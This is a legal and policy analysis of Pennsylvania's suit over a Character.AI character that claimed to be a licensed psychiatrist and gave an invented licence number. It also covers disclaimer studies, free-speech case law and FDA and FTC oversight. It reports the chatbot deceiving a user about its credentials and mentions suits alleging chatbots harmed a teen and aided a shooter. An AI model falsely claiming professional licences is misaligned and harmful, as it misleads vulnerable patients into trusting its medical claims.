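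It is harder to say whether the investigator asked in earnest. He had invented his symptoms, so it was easy for him to remember that the chat was fiction. Ellen Hengesbach made this point about her own test in STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025). She found it easy to remember because her diagnoses were invented too, and she wondered whether it would be as easy for someone whose feelings were real. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that investigators and reporters are poor guides to how the notices affect patients.

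### Do people act on disclaimers?

The claim that someone who has read the notice can't reasonably be misled (step 2) assumes that notices change how people treat a chatbot's answers. Recent experiments suggest that they don't reliably do so.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot answered questions about problems such as chest pain, a rash or a child's fever. Seven of the answers included a disclaimer. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to nearly 90% for answers with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to nearly 90% for answers without one. The advice may have mattered more than the disclaimer. Among the answers with disclaimers, the share was highest for one that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which most participants recognised as inaccurate,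 and lowest for accurate advice about a rash. The study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers, because their wording varied and the researchers did not test the same answer with and without one. Participants also reported only what they thought they would do.

The position of a notice may not matter much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Position made no significant difference to how much participants said the disclaimer influenced them. This measure looks unreliable, though, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one. Participants trusted the medical paragraphs most, rating them 4.15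 out of 5 on average, although three of the four versions carried a notice that this was not medical advice.

Some of Todkar's participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. If this reaction is common, a notice meant to protect the company could make its characters more convincing. The sample is far too small, and has too many people with master's degrees, to tell how common the reaction is.

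*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the best evidence, a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants received advice from an AI as they answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried three ways to reduce overreliance, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, like the one below Character.AI's text box. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

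Stronger warnings may not undo a chatbot's claim to be a doctor. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested telling some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of the AI's advice. Only one of four experiments found that this helped.

None of this research tests the lawsuit's central claim. No chatbot in it posed as a licensed doctor, and nobody asked participants whether they believed it was one. Whether people follow a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether they believe it has a licence. The reasonable user is also partly a legal standard, so a court may hold people to a notice that was in front of them even if surveys show that many ignore it.

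Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that a disclaimer alone undoes a chatbot's claim to be a doctor. They weaken the company's second defence more, that it warns users against relying on characters for professional advice, because most of the experiments measured whether people followed advice. The company could respond with its own data, such as how many users ask medical characters about their licences and what those users do next, but it has not published any in response to the suit.

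### If every role were real

The company's best reply is that a site for fiction could not work if courts took every character's claims literally. A hospital drama, for example, needs a surgeon who claims to be a surgeon. heise online's *Can a chatbot pose as a doctor?* calls Character.AI a special case because it presents itself as a place for fictional role-play and not as a general chatbot. People therefore arrive expecting invented characters. Constitutional protection for fiction may give the company a separate argument.

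The model also can't easily distinguish someone seeking medical help from someone playing a role, because both might ask, "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" Emilie's description had cast the user as a patient before he typed anything, and he had created a character of his own to talk through. The company can argue that he joined a role-play and that both his question and the answer he got fit the scene.

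The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint quotes Character.AI's invitation to "connect, learn, and tell stories". Only the stories are clearly fiction, and it is odd to invite people to learn from characters while telling them to disbelieve everything the characters say. The design of the chats also works against the disclaimers. As the Consumer Federation of America points out, the chats look like text messages between two people, and three dots appear before each reply as if someone were typing.

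More warnings would also have drawbacks. Robo Rhythms complains that existing warnings already appear on plainly harmless characters, and users who see a medical warning on Thanos may learn to ignore it on a psychiatrist. Davison told Smith that interrupting users every 60 seconds to remind them they were talking to an AI would make their conversations shorter and less enjoyable. He concluded that companies would probably not do enough without regulation, since their incentives favour systems that are more likely to mislead people.

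The reply is persuasive for titles. If "Doctor of psychiatry" in a character's description were enough to break the law, the company would have to remove every fictional doctor from its site or remain in breach. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, and could do so by relying on the notices, which help to show that a title on this site usually describes a fictional role.

This argument is less persuasive for licence numbers. Phone numbers in American films often start with 555 so that they don't reach a real person, and audiences follow the story anyway. Similarly, a character could play a psychiatrist and step out of the role only when someone asks whether it is licensed in a real state. The notice would then appear where a patient would look for it. Because the company can't tell which users are patients, it has reason to give all of them the honest answer. That answer would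 briefly interrupt the story for a player, but an invented number may lead a patient to trust the rest of what the character says about her depression.

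## Whether free-speech law protects the chatbot's words

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech, so it could limit what the Board can get a court to order. It would probably allow an order that stops characters from falsely claiming to be licensed, but an order that stops them from discussing medicine would be much harder to defend. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and, if it is, whether a licensing law may still restrict it.

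Character Technologies does not appear to have raised a free-speech defense in the Pennsylvania case. Its public response has been about fiction and disclaimers. But it relied on the First Amendment in an earlier lawsuit in Florida, and it could make similar arguments in Pennsylvania.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, some of its developers and Google in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In his last months, he had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

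The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. By Conway's account, they relied on users' right to receive what the chatbots write rather than their own right to publish it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writes that the company avoided saying whether it was the publisher, perhaps so that it could still deny being one if somebody sued it for defamation. He thinks the company also gave up some of its strongest free-speech arguments by doing this.

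On May 21, 2025, Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. They had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but she thought they had not shown how the two are alike. She also cited Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggests that a platform's choices might get less protection if it leaves them to an AI tool.

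Yet Conway also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could assert this right for them. If the output isn't speech, though, it is hard to see what users have a right to receive. Most likely, she was leaving the main question for later. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls her ruling a "punt". The AP's headline that she rejected the argument that chatbots have free speech rights is misleading, because the defendants had claimed rights for users, not for the software.

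Garcia's claim that the company engaged in deceptive practices also went ahead. It was based partly on some characters having labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and descriptions that listed expertise in particular treatments. Goldman objected that the labels sounded more like gameplay than marketing for licensed services. The company now says something similar about Emilie.

The company asked Conway for permission to file an immediate appeal (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*), but the case ended without a ruling from an appeals court. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed "in principle" to settle it along with several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or to reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and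 Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's order does not bind judges in Pennsylvania, and it gives them little guidance because of the word "prepared".

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, backed the company's request to appeal. In its brief, FIRE (2025) argued that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whoever holds the right to it. It said that developers express themselves by choosing the training material and fine-tuning the model, and users do so by steering it with their messages. FIRE compared Setzer's chats to talking with an impersonator dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character, which it said a court would surely protect. If AI output were not speech, FIRE warned, the government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials or require them to leave the Tuskegee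 Airmen out of answers about military history. EFF, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued the opposite in the same case, writing that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates text by applying statistics to its training data. Garcia's lawyers relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court's flag-burning case, to argue that speech requires an intention to convey a particular message. The company replied that its characters' words are "pure speech", so nobody has to prove intent, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company's argument seems stronger, because a sentence usually has a meaning that anyone can read, while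 burning a flag could mean nothing at all, so a court needs to know what the person meant by it.

FIRE's argument is persuasive for AI output in general, but it is weakest for a made-up licence number. FIRE quotes *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an April 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Illinois protected algorithms that "generated words and images its human creators intended". Presumably nobody at Character Technologies intended Emilie to give the number PS306189. The developers' choices arguably shaped her manner, but the number doesn't express anyone's view. The users' right to receive speech doesn't help much either, because a patient who asks for a licence number has no interest in receiving a false one, though a player might want one for the story.

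Still, the Board would be unwise to argue that Emilie's words are not speech. FIRE points out that if a model's output isn't speech, it can't defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement. Holding oneself out as licensed also requires a claim. If "I actually am licensed in PA" is only a statistical pattern without a message, the company can answer that nobody claimed anything. A court could avoid this problem by applying the licensing law according to what a user would understand and the First Amendment according to what a human meant. But the Board doesn't need such a fine distinction if it can show that the state may restrict the claim even if it is speech.

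Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reports that, as of July 2026, courts had still given no "definitive guidance" on the matter. FIRE cites other decisions that seem to assume AI output is speech, such as *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI images and recordings of election candidates. But *Kohls* came before Conway's order and concerned material that people make and distribute with AI, which is easier to attribute to a human speaker than a chatbot's reply.

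The closest free-speech ruling since then concerned a different activity, how platforms block and recommend content. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects platforms when they block content but refused to accept that it protects them when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the decision. At most, the ruling would affect how Character.AI presents its characters to users.

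Two pending cases are more relevant. In the first, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for libel over statements its AI tools generated. One dispute is how to prove "actual malice", which the First Amendment requires public figures to prove in libel suits (Calvert, 2026, *Defamation by AI Hallucination*). In the second, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

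### From NIFLA to Chiles

If a chatbot's output is speech, the Board must explain why a licensing law can restrict it. For years, some lower courts let states regulate "professional speech", meaning what licensed professionals say to their clients, more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law requiring crisis pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to their clients.

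The Court kept two exceptions. A state can require professionals to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and it can regulate their conduct even if doing so incidentally affects what they say. For example, surgeons have to explain the risks of an operation because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault. The Court also left room for other restrictions if a state could prove they belonged to a long tradition.

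Colorado tried to meet that test in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026, a month before Pennsylvania sued. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor who treats clients only by talking with them. State law barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition. Eight justices sided with Chiles. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to her, discriminated based on viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows.

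Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, not expression. Gorsuch answered that "the First Amendment is no word game" and that talk doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it therapy. He was also unconvinced by the history, because the first state bill to license counsellors seemed to date only from 1976 and licensing laws had traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their opinions. He didn't accept malpractice law as a precedent either, because a patient who sues has to prove an injury.

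Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law that restricts speech on a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". Courts might not need to apply the strictest review to such laws when they cover what doctors and counsellors say to patients. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that states' long-standing power over medicine, including treatment that consists of words, should have decided the case.

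### Alvarez and the right to lie about oneself

Emilie's claim to be licensed does not fall outside the First Amendment merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered the case of Xavier Alvarez, a California water district board member who falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal law made such lies a crime. The government argued, citing laws against fraud and defamation, that false statements in general deserve no protection. The Court rejected that argument and struck down the conviction, although no single opinion had a majority.

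Alvarez and Emilie both falsely claimed an honour or status that only a government can grant, and nobody seems to have been hurt in either case. But Alvarez was boasting to people who had no decision to make, while Emilie was answering somebody who had described symptoms of depression and asked about an assessment. The justices who sided with Alvarez also distinguished his boast from lies told to obtain money or other benefits, and from impersonating an official. A false claim to be a doctor is much closer to those than to a boast.

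### An order against false licence claims

The Board's best argument is that it would be policing qualifications, which Gorsuch says licensing laws have traditionally done. An order against false licence claims would not favour any opinion about depression or its treatment. Anyone could still criticise the licensing system, and a licensed psychiatrist could still say that she is licensed.

The Board can also point to a much longer history than Colorado could, since Colorado's started in 1976. West Virginia required doctors to have a certificate in 1882, and in 1918 Pennsylvania's highest court treated presenting oneself as a doctor as a form of practising medicine. That may be the kind of tradition that *NIFLA* left room for. The defendants in the old Pennsylvania cases had also treated patients, which weakens the precedent, but the Board's historical argument is still far stronger than Colorado's.

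Even if the court found no such tradition, the order might survive strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state would have to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Protecting patients from false doctors would surely be a compelling interest. The order would also be narrow, because a character could still discuss everything else, including depression.

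The company has at least three replies. One is that the Medical Practice Act requires no proof of intent or harm. In *Chiles*, the Court noted that demanding proof requirements can give protected speech "breathing room". The lack of such requirements makes holding out easy to prove under the Act, but it also makes the Act's ban harder to defend under the Constitution. The state's criminal ban on posing as a licensed professional would be easier to defend on this point because it requires a further act besides the lie.

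The Board could answer that a judge can add the missing protection for speech by reading the Act to cover only claims that a reasonable user would take as real. An order about future conduct also threatens speech less than a prison sentence for a past lie, although the company could be penalized for violating it.

The company could also argue that the state has a less restrictive remedy. In *Alvarez*, the main opinion suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could expose a false claim. Pennsylvania already has a database like this for licences, called PALS. But many patients ask a doctor about a licence instead of looking it up, and a search might not expose a chatbot that gives a real doctor's licence number, as one reportedly did to WNEP.

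The third reply, about fiction, is the strongest, but like the disclaimer defence, it is more convincing for a character that calls itself a doctor than for one that gives a licence number. If the order barred characters from calling themselves doctors, a higher court would probably strike that part down or read it narrowly. The Commonwealth Court could avoid this by barring only claims to hold a licence from a real state.

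### An order against medical conversation

The Shapiro Administration announced that it wanted to stop companion bots from giving medical advice and from posing as licensed professionals. In its petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State asks more vaguely for an end to the unlawful practice of medicine, which could include both. If it includes medical advice, *Chiles* becomes a serious problem for the Board.

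The Board would presumably argue that diagnosing patients is conduct and that the Act affects speech only incidentally. Colorado made a similar argument about therapy and lost. Gorsuch stressed that Chiles did not prescribe drugs or use physical methods, and Emilie cannot do either. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court treated expert advice as speech even though the law at issue mostly regulated conduct. An order forbidding a character to link tiredness and low mood to depression would restrict words because of their content, and those words would not be incidental to any operation or prescription.

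Emilie's offer to carry out an assessment is a harder case. In *Chiles*, the Court confirmed that states can restrict speech that is closely tied to a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. The Board could argue that Emilie was offering an illegal service, since the Act bans unlicensed people from offering to practise. But the assessment would have consisted of questions and answers, and if the First Amendment protects that conversation, the offer promotes no separate unlawful conduct. Relying on the offer therefore helps the Board under the Act, but it could bring back the constitutional question that the Board can avoid by relying on Emilie's claim to hold a licence.

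NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, says *Chiles* defeats attempts to present a ban on certain AI recommendations as a regulation of business conduct. That reads the case too broadly, because Colorado's law favoured one side of a debate. Pennsylvania's law bans an unlicensed person from diagnosing depression whether they recommend medication, exercise or prayer for it (with an exception for spiritual healing). Kagan would review that sort of viewpoint-neutral restriction less strictly, but only Sotomayor joined her opinion, and the majority repeated the general rule that content-based restrictions get strict scrutiny.

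Colorado also conceded that "life coaches" and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. Character Technologies might cite this as evidence that states can let unlicensed people talk about mental health without disaster. The evidence is weak because Pennsylvania can define medical practice more broadly than Colorado defines counselling, but the concession does make it harder to claim that only licensed professionals can be allowed to have such conversations.

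The Board would struggle to satisfy strict scrutiny. A ban on medical conversation would cover accurate answers as well as dangerous ones, and the petition identifies no dangerous advice from Emilie. The state could pursue its aim with a narrower rule, such as one against telling users to stop taking a prescribed drug. Conway also recognised in Florida that users have an interest in receiving the speech, and that interest is much stronger for a sensible explanation of depression than for an invented licence number.

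The company's argument could also undermine licensing for human psychiatrists. Much of psychiatry consists of asking questions and interpreting the answers. If the First Amendment protected all such talk, an untrained person could open a psychiatric practice as long as he was honest about his lack of a licence and prescribed nothing. The Supreme Court did not go that far in *Chiles*, where the counsellor had a licence and no one challenged the requirement to get one. A court might still let states require a licence for personal diagnosis while protecting general medical information, but it would then have to decide which of the two a chatbot provides when it applies general knowledge to one user's symptoms.

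The company would also have to choose whose rights to assert. If it calls Emilie's words its own speech, it undermines its claim that users created the characters, along with any Section 230 defence that depends on that claim. If it relies on users' right to listen, as it did in Florida, it can avoid saying who the speaker is. That argument would suit a challenge to a ban on medical conversation, but it would do little to defend the licence number, where the company most needs a defence.

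## Medical devices, deceptive marketing and the federal regulators

Pennsylvania has treated Emilie as a licensing problem, but two federal agencies could also take an interest in the character. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, including some software, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against businesses that deceive consumers. Neither appears to have taken enforcement action against Character Technologies over characters that pose as doctors. The FTC has demanded information from the company about its characters. The FDA is working on a policy for generative AI, but it may never apply to a service like Character.AI.

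Regulatory responsibilities are clearly divided for older products. The FDA regulates the sale of scalpels, a state board decides who may operate with them, and the FTC can step in if a maker advertises them with made-up success rates. A chatbot that diagnoses people is harder to classify because it is a product doing a practitioner's work. Chris Robertson, who teaches law and public health at Boston University, told Payne that it is a fallacy to treat this as a choice between federal and state law. A product can be a medical device and also try to practise medicine.

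### When software is a medical device

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers products, other than drugs, meant to affect the body's structure or functions. Because the definition depends largely on intended use, a toy stethoscope sold for play isn't a medical device, even if a child can hear a heartbeat through it.

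In its commentary on Pennsylvania's suit, the law firm Cooley explains that the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, its advertising, the circumstances of its distribution and the company's statements about it. Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, in which a federal court held that a manufacturer can't escape the law merely by saying that it didn't intend to sell a device. The firm concludes that disclaimers don't change a product's status either, and may even show that the company knew the law.

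There is some evidence that Emilie meets this test. Cooley contrasts a chatbot that gives generic tips on managing stress with one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. Emilie offered an assessment, which puts the character closer to the second kind. The company also appears to add a special notice to some therapist and psychiatrist characters, so it presumably knows that people bring their problems to these characters.

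The evidence against a medical purpose is probably stronger. Character Technologies describes its service as entertainment, the same service offers pirate and detective characters, and the petition doesn't allege that the company promotes it for treating depression. Most of the evidence for a medical purpose would be the chatbot's title, which a user probably wrote, and its replies, which the model generated. It is unclear whether either counts as the company's own statement about what its product is for. The FDA would therefore face the same question of responsibility as the Board.

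The FDA would also have to decide which product it was regulating. Its authority covers only software functions that meet the definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so one part of an app can be a device while the rest is not. But Character.AI uses one model for every character and has no separate psychiatry function, so the FDA would have to treat either a character's seven-word description or the whole platform as the device. Both options seem awkward, and an entertainment platform whose characters talk about depression may well fall outside the definition.

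A chatbot is much easier to classify as a medical device when the company markets it for health. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, criticises the FDA for leaving ChatGPT Health unregulated. OpenAI could hardly deny that a product with that name is for health, although it could still argue that the product only informs people and doesn't diagnose them.

### The exceptions for wellness and decision support

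Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, and two of the exclusions matter for chatbots. One covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The other covers some "clinical decision support" software, which gives health professionals recommendations and lets them check the reasons themselves.

The FDA revised its policies on clinical decision support software and wellness products in January 2026. It will now be more lenient towards some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The agency also said it would not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure things like blood glucose. This followed a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of wearable devices,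 that had confused the industry about which claims companies could make. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* stresses that the wellness policy still applies only to low-risk products whose makers don't claim that they diagnose or treat disease.

Dexcom, for example, used this leeway in 2024 when it added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no prior submission to the FDA, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported.

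Neither exception would help Character.AI much with Emilie. The decision-support exception requires a professional who can check the recommendation, and Emilie was talking to someone who presented himself as a patient. The other exception covers encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and an offer to assess depression goes beyond that because depression is a disease. A character that suggested regular sleep and a daily walk to someone who felt flat might qualify. If Character.AI escapes the FDA's rules, it is more likely to be because of its stated purpose than because of the January 2026 changes.

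### What the FDA's advisers heard

On November 6, 2025, six months before Pennsylvania sued, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI* describes products ranging from therapy chatbots to diagnostic tools. Payne reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told the meeting that the agency had approved 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health conditions.

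The panel was divided on automated therapy. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, some members thought it could be useful while a person waits to see a clinician, or as a supplement to the 988 suicide hotline. Others feared that a chatbot without human guidance would misdiagnose people or give them wrong advice. Omer Liran, a physician at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, agreed that "something is better than nothing", but only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

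Experts also wanted clearer distinctions between medical devices and wellness products, and between tools that people buy for themselves and tools that a clinician prescribes, according to a summary on Mondaq. Emilie illustrates the need for the first distinction. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, so the FDA had heard about this problem well before Pennsylvania sued.

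### What the FDA has and has not done

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, but none that uses generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. As of November 2026, the agency had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a short report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The report also cites a finding that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

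The FDA has made it easier for some purpose-built products to reach patients. In March 2026 it gave RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't guarantee approval. Its TEMPO pilot programme lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice, so an AI therapist can already treat people on terms the FDA has set.

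In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper measures risk on two scales: how strongly a tool directs its user towards an action (or takes the action itself), and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Emilie's remarks about depression were not very directive, but a mistake could still have severe consequences, since depression can be fatal. A false licence number doesn't fit easily on either scale, because it isn't medical advice.

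The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that it proposes no policy change. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices.

The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance on when a general chatbot, or a character on a role-playing site, becomes a medical device by giving medical advice. It also does not appear to have taken action against a company over such advice. When Payne asked in May whether doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation, the agency declined to comment.

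### Is this inaction?

Critics often describe the FDA's record as inaction, which could mean that the agency lacks the authority to act, has chosen not to, or hasn't finished its work.

Most of the lawyers who have commented think the FDA has the authority, at least over chatbots that diagnose or treat people. Robertson said Congress had been "quite clear" about this. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Payne that the exceptions for software don't apply to autonomous AI. Cooley considers the existing rules "more than sufficient" and attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* mentions legal experts who question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA's paper leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would require new powers.

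The FDA would have a harder time claiming authority over Character.AI because the definition of a medical device depends on intended use. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A user with depression may be at risk on either kind of service, but the FDA probably couldn't extend its oversight that far through guidance alone, because the intended-use test is in the statute. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to stay within that definition.

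There is also evidence that the FDA is holding back by choice. Robertson said the agency was giving companies "carte blanche". The Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for Congress, calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases. Daniel Zinsmaster, a health care lawyer, told Payne that the FDA had declined to comment on a Utah programme in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, saying the programme was outside its purview. If the FDA takes that view of software that evaluates patients and renews their drugs, it is unlikely to pursue a role-playing site. But this is a lawyer's account of the FDA's response, and the agency may only have meant that it doesn't oversee Utah's licensing law.

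The agency's current work in this area mostly concerns products whose makers accept that they are selling medical devices. A policy on how to test such products would not settle whether Emilie is a medical device. The most relevant point in the discussion paper seems to be a risk that Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes as "uncertainty in the bounds of a device's intended use". A general model can shift from one purpose to another during a chat.

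It is therefore unfair to accuse the FDA of "inaction" on purpose-built medical chatbots. The accusation is reasonable for general chatbots that diagnose people, where the agency probably could act and hasn't. It may not apply to Character.AI's characters, because the FDA may not have authority over them.

### Complaints to the FTC

Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC can enforce that ban whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. It generally has to prove that a claim or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A chatbot's false claim to hold a medical licence fits this description well. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

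The American Psychological Association wrote to the FTC about generative AI on December 20, 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) cites the letter as a source on the harms of companion chatbots. The consumer groups' complaint about chatbot therapists followed in June 2025. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action in response to the letter or the complaint.

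In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to respond within 45 days, PPC Land reported. The FTC (2025) asked how each company develops and approves characters, "whether company- or user-created", and how it uses disclosures and advertising to inform users. Character Technologies' answers could be very useful to the Board. If the company reviews characters before the public can find them, it will have more difficulty arguing that it merely hosts what users write.

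The inquiry was probably not a response to the complaints about false therapists. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had encouraged it, wrote that she was concerned about alarming conversations between chatbots and young users, and about reports that employees had warned their companies. The FTC announced the inquiry as a study, under a power that lets it conduct studies without a "specific law enforcement purpose". Such a study can lead to a report, a separate investigation, or no public result.

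No results from the FTC's inquiry have become public. The Congressional Research Service described the inquiry in August 2026, eleven months after it began, and mentioned no findings. This isn't unusual, because the FTC took almost four years to report on an earlier study of social media and video companies.

In the autumn of 2026 the FTC also began investigating several AI companies over potential risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and it later sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas concerned safety incidents, so they did not result from the companion inquiry, but they show that the commission is willing to use its powers against large AI companies.

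An earlier FTC decision, however, could help Character Technologies. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, partly because it thought the order too burdensome, according to Krawiec, a lawyer at Skadden. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and the FTC had blamed the company for what users could do with it. Character Technologies could argue that it too gives users a tool. As with Section 230, that argument is stronger for Emilie's title than for the licence number.

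### Three ways to deal with Emilie

The three regulators would need quite different evidence about the same conversation.

| Regulator | What it would have to prove | What it could obtain | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The company intends the character or the platform for diagnosing or treating disease | A warning letter or, through a court, an order to stop offering the product without authorisation | Months for a letter, probably much longer if the company contests it |
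| FTC | The licence claim would probably mislead a reasonable user on a point that matters, and the company is responsible for it | An order or settlement that bans false claims about credentials | Often a year or more |
| State Board of Medicine | The character held itself out as licensed, and the company is responsible for it | A court order to stop the unlawful practice in Pennsylvania | Under three months from the governor's speech to the filing, with the ruling up to the court |

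The licence number is the Board's best evidence, but it would hardly matter to the FDA. Even a chatbot that tells users it has no licence could be an unauthorised device if its maker offers it for diagnosing depression. The company would then have to seek authorisation. Most AI devices get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, but the FDA hasn't authorised any generative AI device that could serve for comparison. The company would probably have to use a route for novel products or, if the FDA considered the risk high, supply clinical evidence. It seems unlikely that anyone would do this for Emilie, so in practice the character would have to stop offering assessments or be removed. Even with authorisation, the character's claim to a Pennsylvania licence would still be false.

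The FTC's approach fits the false licence claim best, and one order could protect users in every state, though this route is not obviously faster. The commission sued Air AI in 2025 for misleading small businesses about how much they could earn, and it announced a settlement the following year. The settlement banned the company and its owners from selling business opportunities, but they will pay only $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because they can't afford the rest, as CFO Dive reported. A case over Emilie would involve even less money, since the investigator used a free account. It could also face a Section 230 defence, as Pennsylvania's might.

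The Board has the narrowest claim and needs the least evidence, because it doesn't have to establish what the platform is for. But an order based on the licence number wouldn't address the quality of what Emilie tells people about depression.

### Fifty boards or one product rule?

One objection to Pennsylvania's approach is that companies release a chatbot to the entire country at once, so it seems wasteful for fifty states to sue over it under fifty statutes. Licensing boards can punish false claims to a credential, but they have no procedure for testing a model before its release or checking it after an update. They might also be unable to act against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but never mentions a licence. Sharif Vakili, who runs a medical AI company called UpDoc, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors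 and the reactions they provoke.

The objection is persuasive on the quality of medical advice. In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment" modelled on the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face, along with monitoring after a product goes on sale. No licensing board could easily do this for software. The assessment also resembles a licence in some ways, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some people have proposed regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device.

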